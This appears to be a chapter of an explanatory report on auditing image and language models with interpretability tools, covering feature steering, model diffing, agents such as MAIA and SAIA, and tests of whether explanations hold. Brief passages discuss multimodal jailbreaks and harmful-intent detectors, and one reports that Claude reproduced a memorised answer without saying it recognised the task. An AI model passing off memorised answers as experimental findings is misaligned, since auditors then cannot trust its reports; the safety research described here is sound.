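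In one test, the researchers gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised the activation of a feature associated with pencils, the poem took on the attributes of pencils and eventually described nothing else. They could also suppress objects by lowering a feature's activation. When they lowered the knife feature for a photograph of knives and strawberries on a cutting board, LLaVA first mistook the knives for wooden utensils and then left them out, but still described the board and the strawberries. Similarly, LLaVA mistook a laptop for a computer monitor before leaving it out of the description.

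These examples could be lucky choices, so the researchers also steered 1,000 features one at a time and asked LLaVA to describe the white image in one word. They again used CLIP to measure how closely the word matched the feature's top images. Steering raised the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259. This increase is about half the gap between the averages for random pairs of images and class names (0.185) and correct pairs (0.283). A test with ten features and 1,000 ordinary photographs gave a similar result.

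This is causal evidence that changing such a feature can change the answer, but it does not establish that the feature, at its ordinary strength, caused any particular answer. To test whether LLaVA had relied on a pencil in a real photograph, an auditor would have to lower the pencil feature for that photograph and ask the question again.

### What changed between two versions of a model?

Auditors often face a model that its developer has updated since the last audit. Model diffing compares the features of the old and new versions to find what changed inside the model. Naghashyar and colleagues applied it to one language model before and after it learned to handle images, and in August 2026 Batra and colleagues extended the work to three models: LLaVA-MORE, PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5-2B.

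They began with a published SAE for each text-only language model and continued its training on activations from the version that handles images, using 50,000 pairs of images and questions. Because the new SAE starts from the old one, a feature should keep its number, and the researchers can compare its direction before and after:

c = (v_old · v_new) / (‖v_old‖ ‖v_new‖)

Cosine similarity measures how closely a feature's direction matches its direction in the old sparse autoencoder (SAE), and it is 1 if the direction has not changed. In PaliGemma 2, 96.4% of about 426,000 features kept their direction, 3.4% changed direction, and 0.2% had no counterpart in the old SAE. An auditor would have to inspect only the last two groups, about 15,000 features.

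For the rest of their analysis, the researchers used a looser definition, calling a feature "adapted" if its similarity was in the lowest quarter and it was active on questions about images. By this definition, 5% of the features in LLaVA-MORE, 13% in InternVL3.5-2B and 20% in PaliGemma 2 were adapted. These shares depend partly on the cutoff, because some features will always be in the lowest quarter, even if little has changed.

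Training the SAE also adds noise. When the researchers retrained the PaliGemma 2 SAE on the same model with a different random seed, about 16% of the features in the layers they checked had a similarity below 0.9 between the two runs. The cutoff for an adapted feature was 0.88. Their top spatial features were more stable, with an average similarity of 0.98, but an auditor would still need to compare SAEs trained with different seeds before attributing a changed feature to a developer's update.

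To find the features behind a model's handling of spatial relations, such as "left of" or "behind", Batra and colleagues looked for features that were active much more often on questions about these relations than on general questions. Of these, they kept the adapted ones that stayed active when a neutral request, such as "Describe how the items are arranged", replaced the question. Then they removed one feature at a time from the model's activations and measured accuracy on yes-or-no questions.

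| Features removed from PaliGemma 2 | Spatial questions (points) | General questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| More active on spatial questions | −15.1 | −25.9 |
| More active on spatial questions, and adapted | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| All three conditions | −12.3 | −0.1 |

With all three conditions, the search found features whose removal harmed spatial answers and little else, whereas without diffing it found features that the model needs for every kind of question. The average losses in the other two models were 10.1 and 14.6 points. These figures describe the features with the largest effects, each tested on the relations it tracks most closely, so they do not measure overall spatial ability.

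The researchers also removed the same ten features from an earlier version of PaliGemma 2, which could process images but had not yet learned to follow instructions. The average loss was 3.2 points, compared with 12.3 in the later version. The loss for "right side of" rose from 2.1 to 30.6, while the loss for "ahead of" was 10.3 in both versions. This suggests that the model began to rely on the "right side of" feature during the later training but already relied on the "ahead of" feature. Some of the average difference may arise because the researchers had picked the features for their large effects in the later version.

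Batra and colleagues also tested how much these features depend on the picture by replacing the image with a plain grey one while keeping the text. This reduced the activation of features for reading text in images by 36.8%, but that of the spatial features by only 8.3%. They conclude that both kinds are grounded in the image, although the spatial features kept more than 90% of their activation when the image was replaced.

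They also applied the method to safety, using requests that are harmful only when combined with an image. In PaliGemma 2, removing one of the 1,061 candidate features reduced the share of successful attacks by 9.7 percentage points on average, as judged by another AI model. In each of six categories of harm, removing the best feature reduced it by 18 to 28 points, with almost no effect on answers to general questions. But removing some of the candidates made the model produce broken text instead of a refusal, which an auditor who counted only harmful answers could mistake for an improvement.

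Features were less useful for improving the model. Adding a single feature's direction raised spatial accuracy by 2.6 points, while a simpler method that needs no SAE raised it by 9.0 points. The simpler method adds the average difference between activations for correct and incorrect captions. Using more layers and adding the feature's direction as well brought the gain to 12.6 points.

This kind of diffing also requires the weights of both versions, an SAE for the older one, and the same underlying architecture in both. If the hypothetical employer retrained its hiring software, an auditor with all of these could list the features that had changed, but would still have to show that one of those features affected applicants' scores.

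## Can an AI agent run the investigation by itself?

The tools described so far follow a fixed procedure. They can name a neuron or a feature, but when the name looks doubtful, a person has to design and set up the next test. An interpretability agent is an AI system that designs and runs experiments to explain another model. It receives each result before planning the next experiment, so it can follow up on surprising results.

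In 2023, the MIT group behind MAIA introduced the Automated Interpretability Agent (AIA), a language model that sends inputs to an unfamiliar system, reads the outputs and describes what the system does. The group also built FIND, a collection of test systems with known behaviour, to check whether such descriptions are accurate. According to *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, AIA could explore inputs only through language, which limited the experiments it could run. MAIA, which followed in April 2024, can also examine, generate and edit images.

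### How MAIA investigates a neuron

The user types a request, for example to describe a certain neuron in CLIP or to find the contexts in which a classifier fails to recognise labradors. The request goes to GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI, along with a manual for two sets of Python commands, called classes. GPT-4V writes a short program, a computer runs it and returns the results, and GPT-4V then writes the next program.

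The System class gives MAIA access to the model under study. MAIA supplies a list of images and gets back the neuron's activation for each, with a copy of the image that highlights the active region. The Tools class contains the equipment for experiments:

- The exemplar tool finds the 15 images that activate the neuron most strongly in a part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.
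- The image generator, Stable Diffusion, draws new pictures from descriptions that MAIA writes.
- The image editor changes one thing in a picture, for example by replacing a dog with a cat, so that MAIA can compare the activations before and after.
- The description tools send images to a second instance of GPT-4V, which doesn't know the hypotheses or the earlier experiments. It describes each image or says what a group of images has in common.
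- The log stores images, activations and notes for later steps. MAIA decides what to store, and it cannot use unlogged results later.

In one investigation described in an MIT CSAIL news release, MAIA examined a neuron whose exemplars showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of their chins and necks. MAIA hypothesised that the neuron responded to facial expressions, to chins or to neckties. The exemplars were not enough to show which was right, since a portrait of someone in a tie usually contains all three. MAIA therefore generated and edited images to test each hypothesis separately. When it added a bow tie to a picture of a face, the neuron's activation increased, which favours the necktie hypothesis over the other two.

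MAIA's instructions are to continue until it has proved or disproved every hypothesis, and then to write a full description and a short label. If the neuron responds to several unrelated things, MAIA is supposed to give each its own label. The release does not include the final label for the necktie neuron.

Editing the picture is a causal intervention on the input only, so it does not reveal whether the neuron affects the model's answer.

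One of the instructions could also mislead an auditor. It tells MAIA to update its hypotheses only if the new images activate the neuron more strongly than earlier ones did, which directs the search towards the strongest responses. If MAIA followed this instruction while studying CLIP's neuron for African countries, it could miss the neuron's weaker response to ethnicity and never report it.

### How accurate are MAIA's descriptions?

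The researchers tested MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three image models: ResNet-152, DINO and the image half of a CLIP model. They compared its descriptions with those of MILAN, an earlier tool that describes exemplars without running experiments. Eight interpretability researchers also described a quarter of the neurons, using MAIA's own tools. They typically needed seven rounds of experiments per neuron, and as many as 39 for the hardest.

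Nobody knows the right description of a neuron in a trained model, so the researchers tested how well each description predicted activations on new images. For a description such as "intricate masks", GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for pictures that should activate the neuron, such as a Venetian mask, and seven for neutral pictures, such as a red bus. A separate instance of GPT-4 then looked through the prompts from all the methods and matched each description with the seven that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it worst. An image generator drew the pictures, and the researchers measured the neuron's activations. These are the averages for the best-fitting pictures, where higher is better:

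| Model | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| CLIP | 2.79 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

Most of MAIA's lead over MILAN comes from later layers. In the last tested block of ResNet-152, MAIA averaged 7.10 and MILAN 5.41, but in the block before it, both averaged 1.28. The experts averaged 2.59 there, but they described only about six neurons, so their average is uncertain.

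The researchers say this test mainly compares methods. If all three descriptions of a neuron are wrong, the pictures may all fail to activate it, but the least bad description still ranks first.

To create a test with known answers, the researchers built 85 synthetic neurons. Each combines two existing programs to find and outline whatever a text names, so that text is the neuron's true description. Some neurons respond to one concept, such as stripes, some to either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments, and some to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash.

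Paid judges saw the true description and two competing ones, and chose the closer match. They preferred MAIA to MILAN in 73% of comparisons, MAIA to the human experts in 53%, and the experts to MILAN in 83%. The experts had again described only a quarter of the neurons, so the 53% figure is weak evidence that MAIA outperforms them. The judges also had to choose one description even if both were poor. Synthetic neurons are limited to concepts that the two programs can detect, which excludes edges and patterns such as the spoke-like arrangement of flower petals and bicycle wheels.

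The researchers also tested MAIA with only exemplars or only generated images, and its descriptions were less accurate on average than when it had both. Replacing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3, a newer image generator from OpenAI, raised the average activation from 3.56 to 4.64 for ResNet-152 and from 3.62 to 4.34 for CLIP, but lowered it from 1.98 to 1.88 for DINO. The researchers suggest that the quality of the tools may limit MAIA more than its ability to use them, though the DINO result gives this explanation less support.

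### The search for bias in ImageNet classes

Users set MAIA's task in ordinary language, so it can do more than describe neurons. The researchers also had it find which neurons in a dog classifier responded to the background instead of the breed, and search for bias in ResNet-152's classifications.

For the bias search, the System class returned the probability of an image class instead of a neuron's activation. MAIA was given the class name and looked for settings where the probability was low even though the object was present, or for signs that the model favoured one kind of example. The instructions listed gender, ethnicity, context and breed as possible sources of bias. This search produced the finding about black labradors. For some classes, including flagpoles, MAIA reported no clear preference, so it did not always claim to find bias when asked to look for it.

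The researchers call the search exploratory and say it found only broad kinds of failure. They did not count how many of the reported biases were real or how many MAIA missed. The pictures were also synthetic. If Stable Diffusion drew black labradors less convincingly than yellow ones, the classifier could score them lower even if it had no such bias on photographs, so an auditor would need to repeat the test on photographs of real dogs.

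### Confirmation bias and small samples

MAIA sometimes stops testing too soon. In one case, it generated an underwater picture that activated a neuron more strongly than any of the exemplars. It then wrote an overly specific description based on that picture, without testing whether something more general explained the response. The researchers describe this as confirmation bias. The second instance of GPT-4V is meant to reduce this bias, but it only describes the images and does not decide whether MAIA has tested enough of them.

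The tools also make mistakes. The image editor has trouble with unusual requests, such as replacing a person with a vase, and Stable Diffusion may give a property to the wrong object. MAIA's instructions advise it to replace things instead of removing them, because the editor handles replacements better. When an edit fails, MAIA may take the unchanged activation as evidence against a correct hypothesis.

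The researchers therefore say that people must still supervise MAIA. They add that a model may have problems MAIA fails to find, so an auditor could not use a clean result to certify the model as unbiased.

### An agent that tests its own conclusion

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of agents stopping too soon. Its agent, SAIA, looks for attribute reliance, where a model's output depends on a particular property of the input, such as background or a person's age. SAIA has much the same tools as MAIA but uses a newer model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

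SAIA works in rounds:

1. It forms hypotheses, tests them with generated and edited images, and reaches a conclusion.
2. A separate instance of a language model uses the conclusion to write ten prompts for pictures that should score high and ten for pictures that should score low. All of them contain the object, but only the first ten have the suspected cue.
3. An image generator draws the pictures, and the model under study scores them.
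4. If the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart, SAIA reports its conclusion. Otherwise it reviews the pictures and scores, proposes new hypotheses and begins another round.

In one example, SAIA first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears more readily in educational settings. But among the new pictures, those showing a child interacting with the bear scored highest, whatever the setting, so SAIA revised its hypotheses. The instructions for this step attribute the earlier conclusion to "a fellow scientist", which may make the agent more willing to reject it.

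SAIA can run for up to ten rounds but usually stops after two to four. If no conclusion passes the test, it returns the one that came closest. Ten rounds cost about $3, and each takes 10 to 20 minutes. At that price, an auditor can afford to repeat the investigation and see whether SAIA reaches the same conclusion.

SAIA needs only the scores that a model gives to images, so an outside auditor could obtain its findings through an interface that returns scores. These findings are not internal audit evidence, unlike MAIA's neuron descriptions. The agent also takes over the job of thinking of possible cues, which was the main difficulty in the outcome audit of the hiring software.

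### 130 models with planted cues

To measure how often SAIA is right, Li and colleagues built 130 models, each designed to rely on a particular cue, covering 18 kinds of reliance. Each model combines an object detector with a second program that checks for the cue, such as colour, material, background, the state of an object, or the age or gender of the person with it. For instance, one model detects buses but gives a lower score to any bus that is not red.

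A number called alpha, between 0 and 1, controls the strength of the reliance. The paper's main text says that the model multiplies the score by alpha when the cue is missing, and also that a higher alpha means stronger reliance. These statements conflict, because multiplying by 0.9 would hardly change the score. In the appendix, accuracy falls only slightly when alpha is small and collapses when it is above 0.5. This suggests the following rule, although the paper never prints it and the appendix also once describes an alpha of 1 as "no discount":

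score without the cue = (1 − α) × original score

A blue bus that would normally score 0.80 would score 0.08 in the red-bus model with an alpha of 0.9, and 0.40 with an alpha of 0.5.

Li and colleagues give each description a predictiveness score. They generate ten pictures that should score high according to the description and ten that should score low, then use a threshold to classify the model's actual scores as high or low.

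predictiveness = pictures with the predicted result / all pictures

For the description "prefers red buses", nine of the ten red buses might score high and seven of the ten other buses might score low. The predictiveness score would be (9 + 7) / 20, or 0.80. A description that has nothing to do with the model should average about 0.50, because the model would give both groups high scores equally often.

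Even the true description may not reach 1. With an alpha of 0.5, a clear picture of a blue bus could score 0.45 and a poor picture of a red one 0.40, so no threshold would put both in the right group. A wrong description can also do well. For example, if the image generator often draws red buses when the prompt mentions London, "prefers buses in London" could predict the scores even though the model responds only to colour.

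SAIA's average predictiveness rose over successive rounds and approached that of the true descriptions. Its final score was well above those of MILAN's approach and a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model but no self-test. This comparison somewhat favours SAIA, because its self-test closely resembles the test used to grade it. Li and colleagues therefore also ran ten MAIA-style agents on each model and kept the description with the highest predictiveness. SAIA still did better, so its advantage does not come only from having more attempts.

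SAIA was less accurate when the planted cue went against a stereotype, as in a model that responded more strongly to aprons on men. Li and colleagues suggest that biases in the language model narrow the range of hypotheses it generates. The image generator also showed bias, almost always drawing a man when asked for a person wearing a tie. This makes it hard to notice when a model responds more strongly to ties on women.

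The researchers also tested how SAIA handles a faulty image generator. When they made half of SAIA's requests return unrelated pictures, it noticed the problem in 80% of the affected trials and either ignored the pictures or changed its approach. In another test, they varied how often the generator drew men while SAIA examined a model that gave higher scores to ties worn by men. SAIA found this bias every time, but needed more rounds when most of the pictures showed men.

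### Teachers in classrooms and pedestrians at crosswalks

Li and colleagues then applied SAIA to two existing models. SAIA reported that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms and scientists by traditional laboratories. It also reported that YOLOv8, an object detector that the researchers describe as trained for autonomous driving, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and detects bikers better from behind or at a 45-degree angle.

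They checked these findings on real photographs that either had the cue or lacked it. The table gives the average scores.

| Model and object | Cue | Generated pictures, with / without cue | Real photographs, with / without cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, biker | Rear or 45-degree view | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
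| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

CLIP's scores measure how similar an image is to a phrase such as "a picture of a teacher", while YOLOv8's measure confidence in a detection, so the two models' scores are not comparable. On real photographs, all the differences are in the expected direction, but the gap shrank from 0.05 to 0.02 for teachers and from 0.06 to 0.01 for a cue that SAIA reported for wine glasses. The paper does not report how much scores varied between photographs, so the smallest gaps may not mean much.

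The pedestrian gap doubled, from 0.21 to 0.42. This would be a serious weakness in a car, because people also cross where there is no crosswalk. But photographs with and without crosswalks differ in other ways. For example, people at crosswalks may be closer to the camera, and YOLOv8 may detect larger figures more easily. A better test would erase the crosswalk from a photograph, leave the pedestrian unchanged and compare the two scores.

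Li and colleagues leave it to users to decide whether a system's reliance on a cue is harmful. A classroom is reasonable evidence that an adult is a teacher if the task is to caption photographs, but using it would be a shortcut in a system meant to recognise a person in any surroundings.

### Models that use two cues

A model may rely on more than one cue. Li and colleagues built five models that gave full scores only when two cues were present, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and five that needed only one of the two. SAIA identified both cues in four of the first five models and in one of the other five. The MAIA-style agent never found both. With so few models, SAIA's difference between the two groups could be due to chance. If both kinds of model were equally hard to diagnose, a split at least this uneven would occur about 20% of the time.

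However, an agent is likely to have more trouble when either cue is enough for a high score. If it changes the wood to metal in a picture of a wooden bench on a beach, the score stays high because the beach is still there, and the agent may wrongly rule out wood. Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA tends to stop once it has found one cue, but this explains only part of the result, since SAIA found neither cue in three of the five models. For the bench model, it reported a preference for traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings. Such benches are often wooden, so the description is close to the truth, but an auditor who relied on it would test the wrong things.

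### Newer agents and simpler loops

Several works from 2026 keep the cycle of proposing and testing but give the language model less freedom. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) object that MAIA's workflow is complex and hard to interpret. Their program repeats the same few steps for every neuron. A small open language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads a scoreboard of concepts and proposes a new one. An image generator draws five pictures of it, and the program records the neuron's average activation and adds the concept to the scoreboard. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a broader concept that might cover the best three.

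For one neuron, the scoreboard began with ImageNet labels that included "pool table" and "dumbbell". The language model then proposed "weightlifting", which activated the neuron more strongly and became the final label. The broader summary, "table-based exercise", scored lower. The scoreboard records every concept the program tried, so a second auditor can see which alternatives were rejected and how much lower they scored.

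Zaigrajew and colleagues tested whether a neuron was more active for generated pictures of its label than for control pictures. LINE's labels passed this test 95% of the time on average, against 84% for CLIP-Dissect and 76% for Describe-and-Dissect, although a software fault lowered the last figure. The comparison did not include MAIA. LINE used the same image generator as the test, and its score fell with a different generator but stayed above those of the older tools.

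They also compared each neuron's activations with how well its label fitted each image in a dataset. LINE's labels again did best overall, but the average correlation was only about 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation may be low partly because few photographs show any one concept. Even so, a label that predicts a neuron's response to pictures made to test it may explain little of the neuron's response to ordinary photographs.

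Agents have also begun to examine sparse autoencoder features, so far in language models. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), repeated testing usually produced better descriptions than a single attempt. When no description fitted, the agent flagged the feature as poorly defined or polysemantic. The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) investigates both what activates a feature and how changing the feature affects the model's output. MAIA's neuron descriptions cover only what activates a neuron.

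Other researchers have automated the search for unwanted cues. *SPELUNKA* (2026) looks for unexpected associations in vision-language models. It uses image captions and a language model to propose candidates, so the auditor does not have to label subgroups in advance. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses only a classifier's output probabilities, without photographs or the name of the class being described. The program generates a picture from a short prompt and records the probability of the class. One language-model agent suggests how to change the prompt, and a second rewrites it. The program also keeps a list of the single words that produce the highest probabilities. Each step takes about 15 seconds, and with up to 1,000 steps, one class can take more than four hours on two specialised processors.

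Carnemolla and colleagues compared the resulting words with the true names of 30 ImageNet classes, using a similarity score on which random words got 0.03. For ResNet-50, UNBOX scored 0.64 and CLIP-Dissect, which examines the model's neurons, scored 0.77. For a vision transformer, which has a different design, UNBOX scored 0.49 and CLIP-Dissect 0.27. Access to a model's internals therefore did not guarantee a better description. But the test rewards words that resemble the class name, whereas an auditor looking for shortcuts wants to find words that don't describe the class.

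Another test of UNBOX used a classifier known to rely on backgrounds as a shortcut. Its dataset, Waterbirds, shows most waterbirds against water and most landbirds against land. A vision-language model described the generated pictures that the classifier scored highly, and the common descriptions included "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds. These match the shortcut, but an image generator would probably draw ducks on water and sparrows on branches anyway. To tell whether the backgrounds came from the classifier's preferences or the generator's defaults, an auditor would have to put the same bird against both backgrounds and compare the classifier's probabilities.

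## How can an auditor tell whether an explanation is true?

The tools described so far produce explanations such as "this neuron responds to neckties" or "this detector relies on crosswalks". An auditor needs a reason to believe an explanation before reporting it. Researchers mostly use four kinds of test, and an explanation can pass one and fail another. Suppose a tool reports that the hiring software marks applicants down for blurred recordings.

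| Test | What the auditor does | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Asks people whether the explanation fits the evidence they see | A convincing explanation that has little to do with the model |
| Prediction | Uses the explanation to predict the scores of new recordings, then checks them | Another cue that usually accompanies blur |
| Causal intervention | Changes only the blur, or the feature for blur, and compares the scores | Effects on other kinds of input, and backup neurons that carry the same information |
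| Planted answer | Builds models with known faults and counts how many the tool finds | Faults unlike the planted ones |

A planted answer tests the tool, not the particular explanation. It helps the auditor judge how far to trust the tool on a model whose faults nobody knows.

### Heat maps that survived random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* how misleading a plausible explanation can be. Saliency maps are the heat maps that attribution methods produce. The researchers replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting at the output. By the end, the network had lost everything it had learned, so a map that explained its decisions should have changed completely.

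Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed when the model's weights were randomized, but those from plain gradients and ordinary GradCAM did. Some other methods gave mixed results. In their maps of a bird, the outline remained visible after several blocks of weights were randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original.

The outline can survive because these methods roughly multiply each pixel by its gradient, the score's sensitivity to that pixel:

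importance of a pixel = pixel value × gradient

In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels have a value of zero, so their importance is zero whatever the network computes. The digit therefore stands out even if the gradients are random.

In another experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network did no better than guessing on new images, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. They also compared the saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model, and some looked strikingly similar.

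A method that fails this check may still be useful for some purposes. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and produced a different map for a random network. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. An auditor should run the check on the audited model, using the kind of images it handles in use.

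### Neuron descriptions that failed two tests

Descriptions in words can be just as persuasive. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They scored each description by how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activations from it. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8, a level only 0.6% of neurons reached.

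The first test was whether a description predicted when its neuron would be active. On average, a neuron was active for 64% of the phrases its description covered, and the description covered 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron. For example, a neuron described as responding to "days of the week" was active for "Wednesday" in one sentence but not for "Thursday" in another.

The original scores had missed such errors because GPT-4 calculated each one from only ten pieces of text, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only for "2000" but has the description "years 2000 and 2001". The error can show up only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If a share p of all texts contains it, then

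chance of noticing the error = 1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance is about 0.5%. An auditor can solve this by using the description to choose test cases, so that half of them contain "2001".

For the causal test, Huang and colleagues used tasks that GPT-2 XL could already do, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". If certain neurons represent the year, giving them the activations they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the model's answer from 2024 to 2001. The researchers made such swaps for descriptions about numbers, verbs, times and places. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions changed the answer about as often as randomly chosen neurons did. Neurons chosen because their activations closely followed the relevant words did much better, but it took hundreds of them, and the researchers found no task in which one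 neuron was enough.

These results apply to single neurons in one old language model, and the descriptions may fit newer models or sparse autoencoder (SAE) features better. Huang and colleagues also point out that any description in words can be vague. One neuron's description was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves open whether a question mark should activate the neuron. More than 30% of the descriptions contained the similarly vague phrase "related to". An auditor therefore has to decide what would count as evidence against a description before testing it.

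### When published findings serve as the answer key

Planted answers avoid this ambiguity, but they are hard to build into a network. In Li and colleagues' test models, the planted cue lies outside the object detector, so the benchmark reveals little about tools that examine neurons. Another test is whether a tool can reproduce human researchers' existing findings. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* and concluded that it can be seriously misleading. One of the researchers, Tamar Rott Shaham, was the first author of the MAIA paper, so their criticism is not hostile to agents.

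The study examined circuits in language models, which are groups of components that together carry out a task. In one task, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had described six circuits for five tasks, with one task covered in two models. Each circuit had between 8 and 64 components, and most of the components were attention heads. The agent received the list of components and had to work out what each one did.

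The agent used Claude Opus 4.1, a language model from Anthropic. For each component, it studied the latest results, proposed three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It could see which words an attention head drew information from, convert the studied model's intermediate activations into predicted words, and replace a component's output with its output for another sentence. Claude then grouped the components by function. The agent made 6,382 tool calls in total, an average of 14.2 per component analysis.

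For comparison, the researchers gave Claude the results of a fixed set of experiments and asked for a description in a single pass. OpenAI's GPT-5 then matched both systems' descriptions with the published ones. Both systems did fairly well, and the agent had no consistent advantage over the single pass.

This could mean that the extra experiments were useless, but the answer key was also doubtful. It labeled one head in the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that the head draws information mainly from the word or word fragment just before. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 examples of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. This is probably well above chance, because the head can attend to many earlier tokens, so the label has some basis. But an agent could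 lose marks for describing the head more accurately.

Claude had also memorised at least one of the answers. When the researchers asked about the circuit for the Mary and John task, it listed the individual heads and their functions without running any experiments. During the study it never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its descriptions did not use the published terms. GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of remembering the same circuit. In another task, Claude could guess something close to the published explanation, apparently without knowing the paper.

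To find out whether Claude was using the experiments at all, the researchers mixed the results with scrambled versions of themselves:

result shown to Claude = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

Accuracy fell substantially when α exceeded 0.7, so memory alone cannot explain the performance. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed, either because Claude could still see the pattern through the noise or because it relied on memory.

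### Swapping parts that should do the same job

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely affect the model's output. Some of a head's weights determine where it draws information from, and others determine what it passes on. The researchers swapped these two sets separately, measured how much the model's next-word predictions changed over 40 examples, and averaged the two results to get a distance between the heads.

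They then used the silhouette score, a standard measure of how well a set of groups fits the distances. For each head,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance from the other heads in its group and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.4, the score is 0.75. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. These are the average scores for the circuits they tested:

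| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups scored higher than random ones for every circuit, which suggests that the test measures something real. But the best published group scored only 0.21, so either the heads in each group are only loosely related or the swaps miss some of what they have in common. The test also checks only the grouping, so the score would not change if a tool grouped five heads correctly but gave them all the wrong description. Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept.

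### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

SAEs raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, because nobody has a list of a model's true features to compare with the features an SAE finds. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, therefore tested whether SAEs were useful for the practical task of detecting harmful intent in messages to Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. Some of the messages contained jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get round a model's safeguards. The team also tested how well each detector worked on new jailbreaks and on messages from new sources.

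The researchers compared the SAE features with a linear probe, which reads the model's activations directly. The probe's score on the new messages, meaning the chance that it ranks a harmful message above a harmless one, was above 0.999. The best single SAE feature did much worse. A detector using about 20 features fitted the training data but was still less reliable than the probe on the new messages. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The SAE also discarded useful information, since a linear probe trained on the original SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored 0.048 lower on the new messages than one trained on the activations themselves.

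SAEs did help in one way, by revealing that only the harmless training messages contained questions. A detector could therefore have learned to look for question marks. The team corrected the data, which probably helped the linear probe too. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could expose such flaws about as well. The paper shares two authors with the DeepMind post, so its support is not fully independent. The DeepMind team decided to lower the priority of basic SAE research but keep SAEs as one of its tools.

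*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea behind the saliency checks to SAEs. The researchers trained SAEs on language models of various sizes and on copies with random weights. A language model then described the features, and the researchers tested whether it could use each description to recognise words that activated the feature. In many settings, the scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones, especially in larger models.

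The descriptions of the random networks' features may well have been accurate. A random network still responds differently to different words, so an SAE can find a feature that activates on one word, and "the word Thursday" would describe it correctly. A good score therefore doesn't show that the network learned the feature. But trained and random networks differed when Heap and colleagues counted how many different words activated each feature. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while those in random networks still responded to only one or a few.

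In an exchange about the DeepMind post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the harmful-intent test was not really a test of SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce a better detector, because there was no strong reason to expect a classifier that uses only a few concepts to work better on new data. He thought a fairer test would let people read the features and remove those a classifier should not use. He and his colleagues had earlier used this approach to stop a classifier from relying on gender, without any examples labelled by gender. He acknowledged that deleting gendered words had since turned out to work well on the same task, which made him less confident in the method.

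One of the post's authors replied that the team had also changed course because other practical tests had failed, SAEs had several known defects, and the few successes seemed narrow. Another commenter pointed out that a probe starts with a human concept, while an SAE might find the model's own, slightly different version of harmful intent. That version might predict the model's behaviour better, even if it matched people's labels less well.

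Both sides thought SAEs could still be useful for suggesting hypotheses. For a known cue such as age, an auditor with labelled examples should probably start with a linear probe and follow it with an intervention. An SAE is more useful when nobody knows which cue to look for, but the auditor should also check whether a simpler search finds the same thing.

### How a tool imports another model's bias

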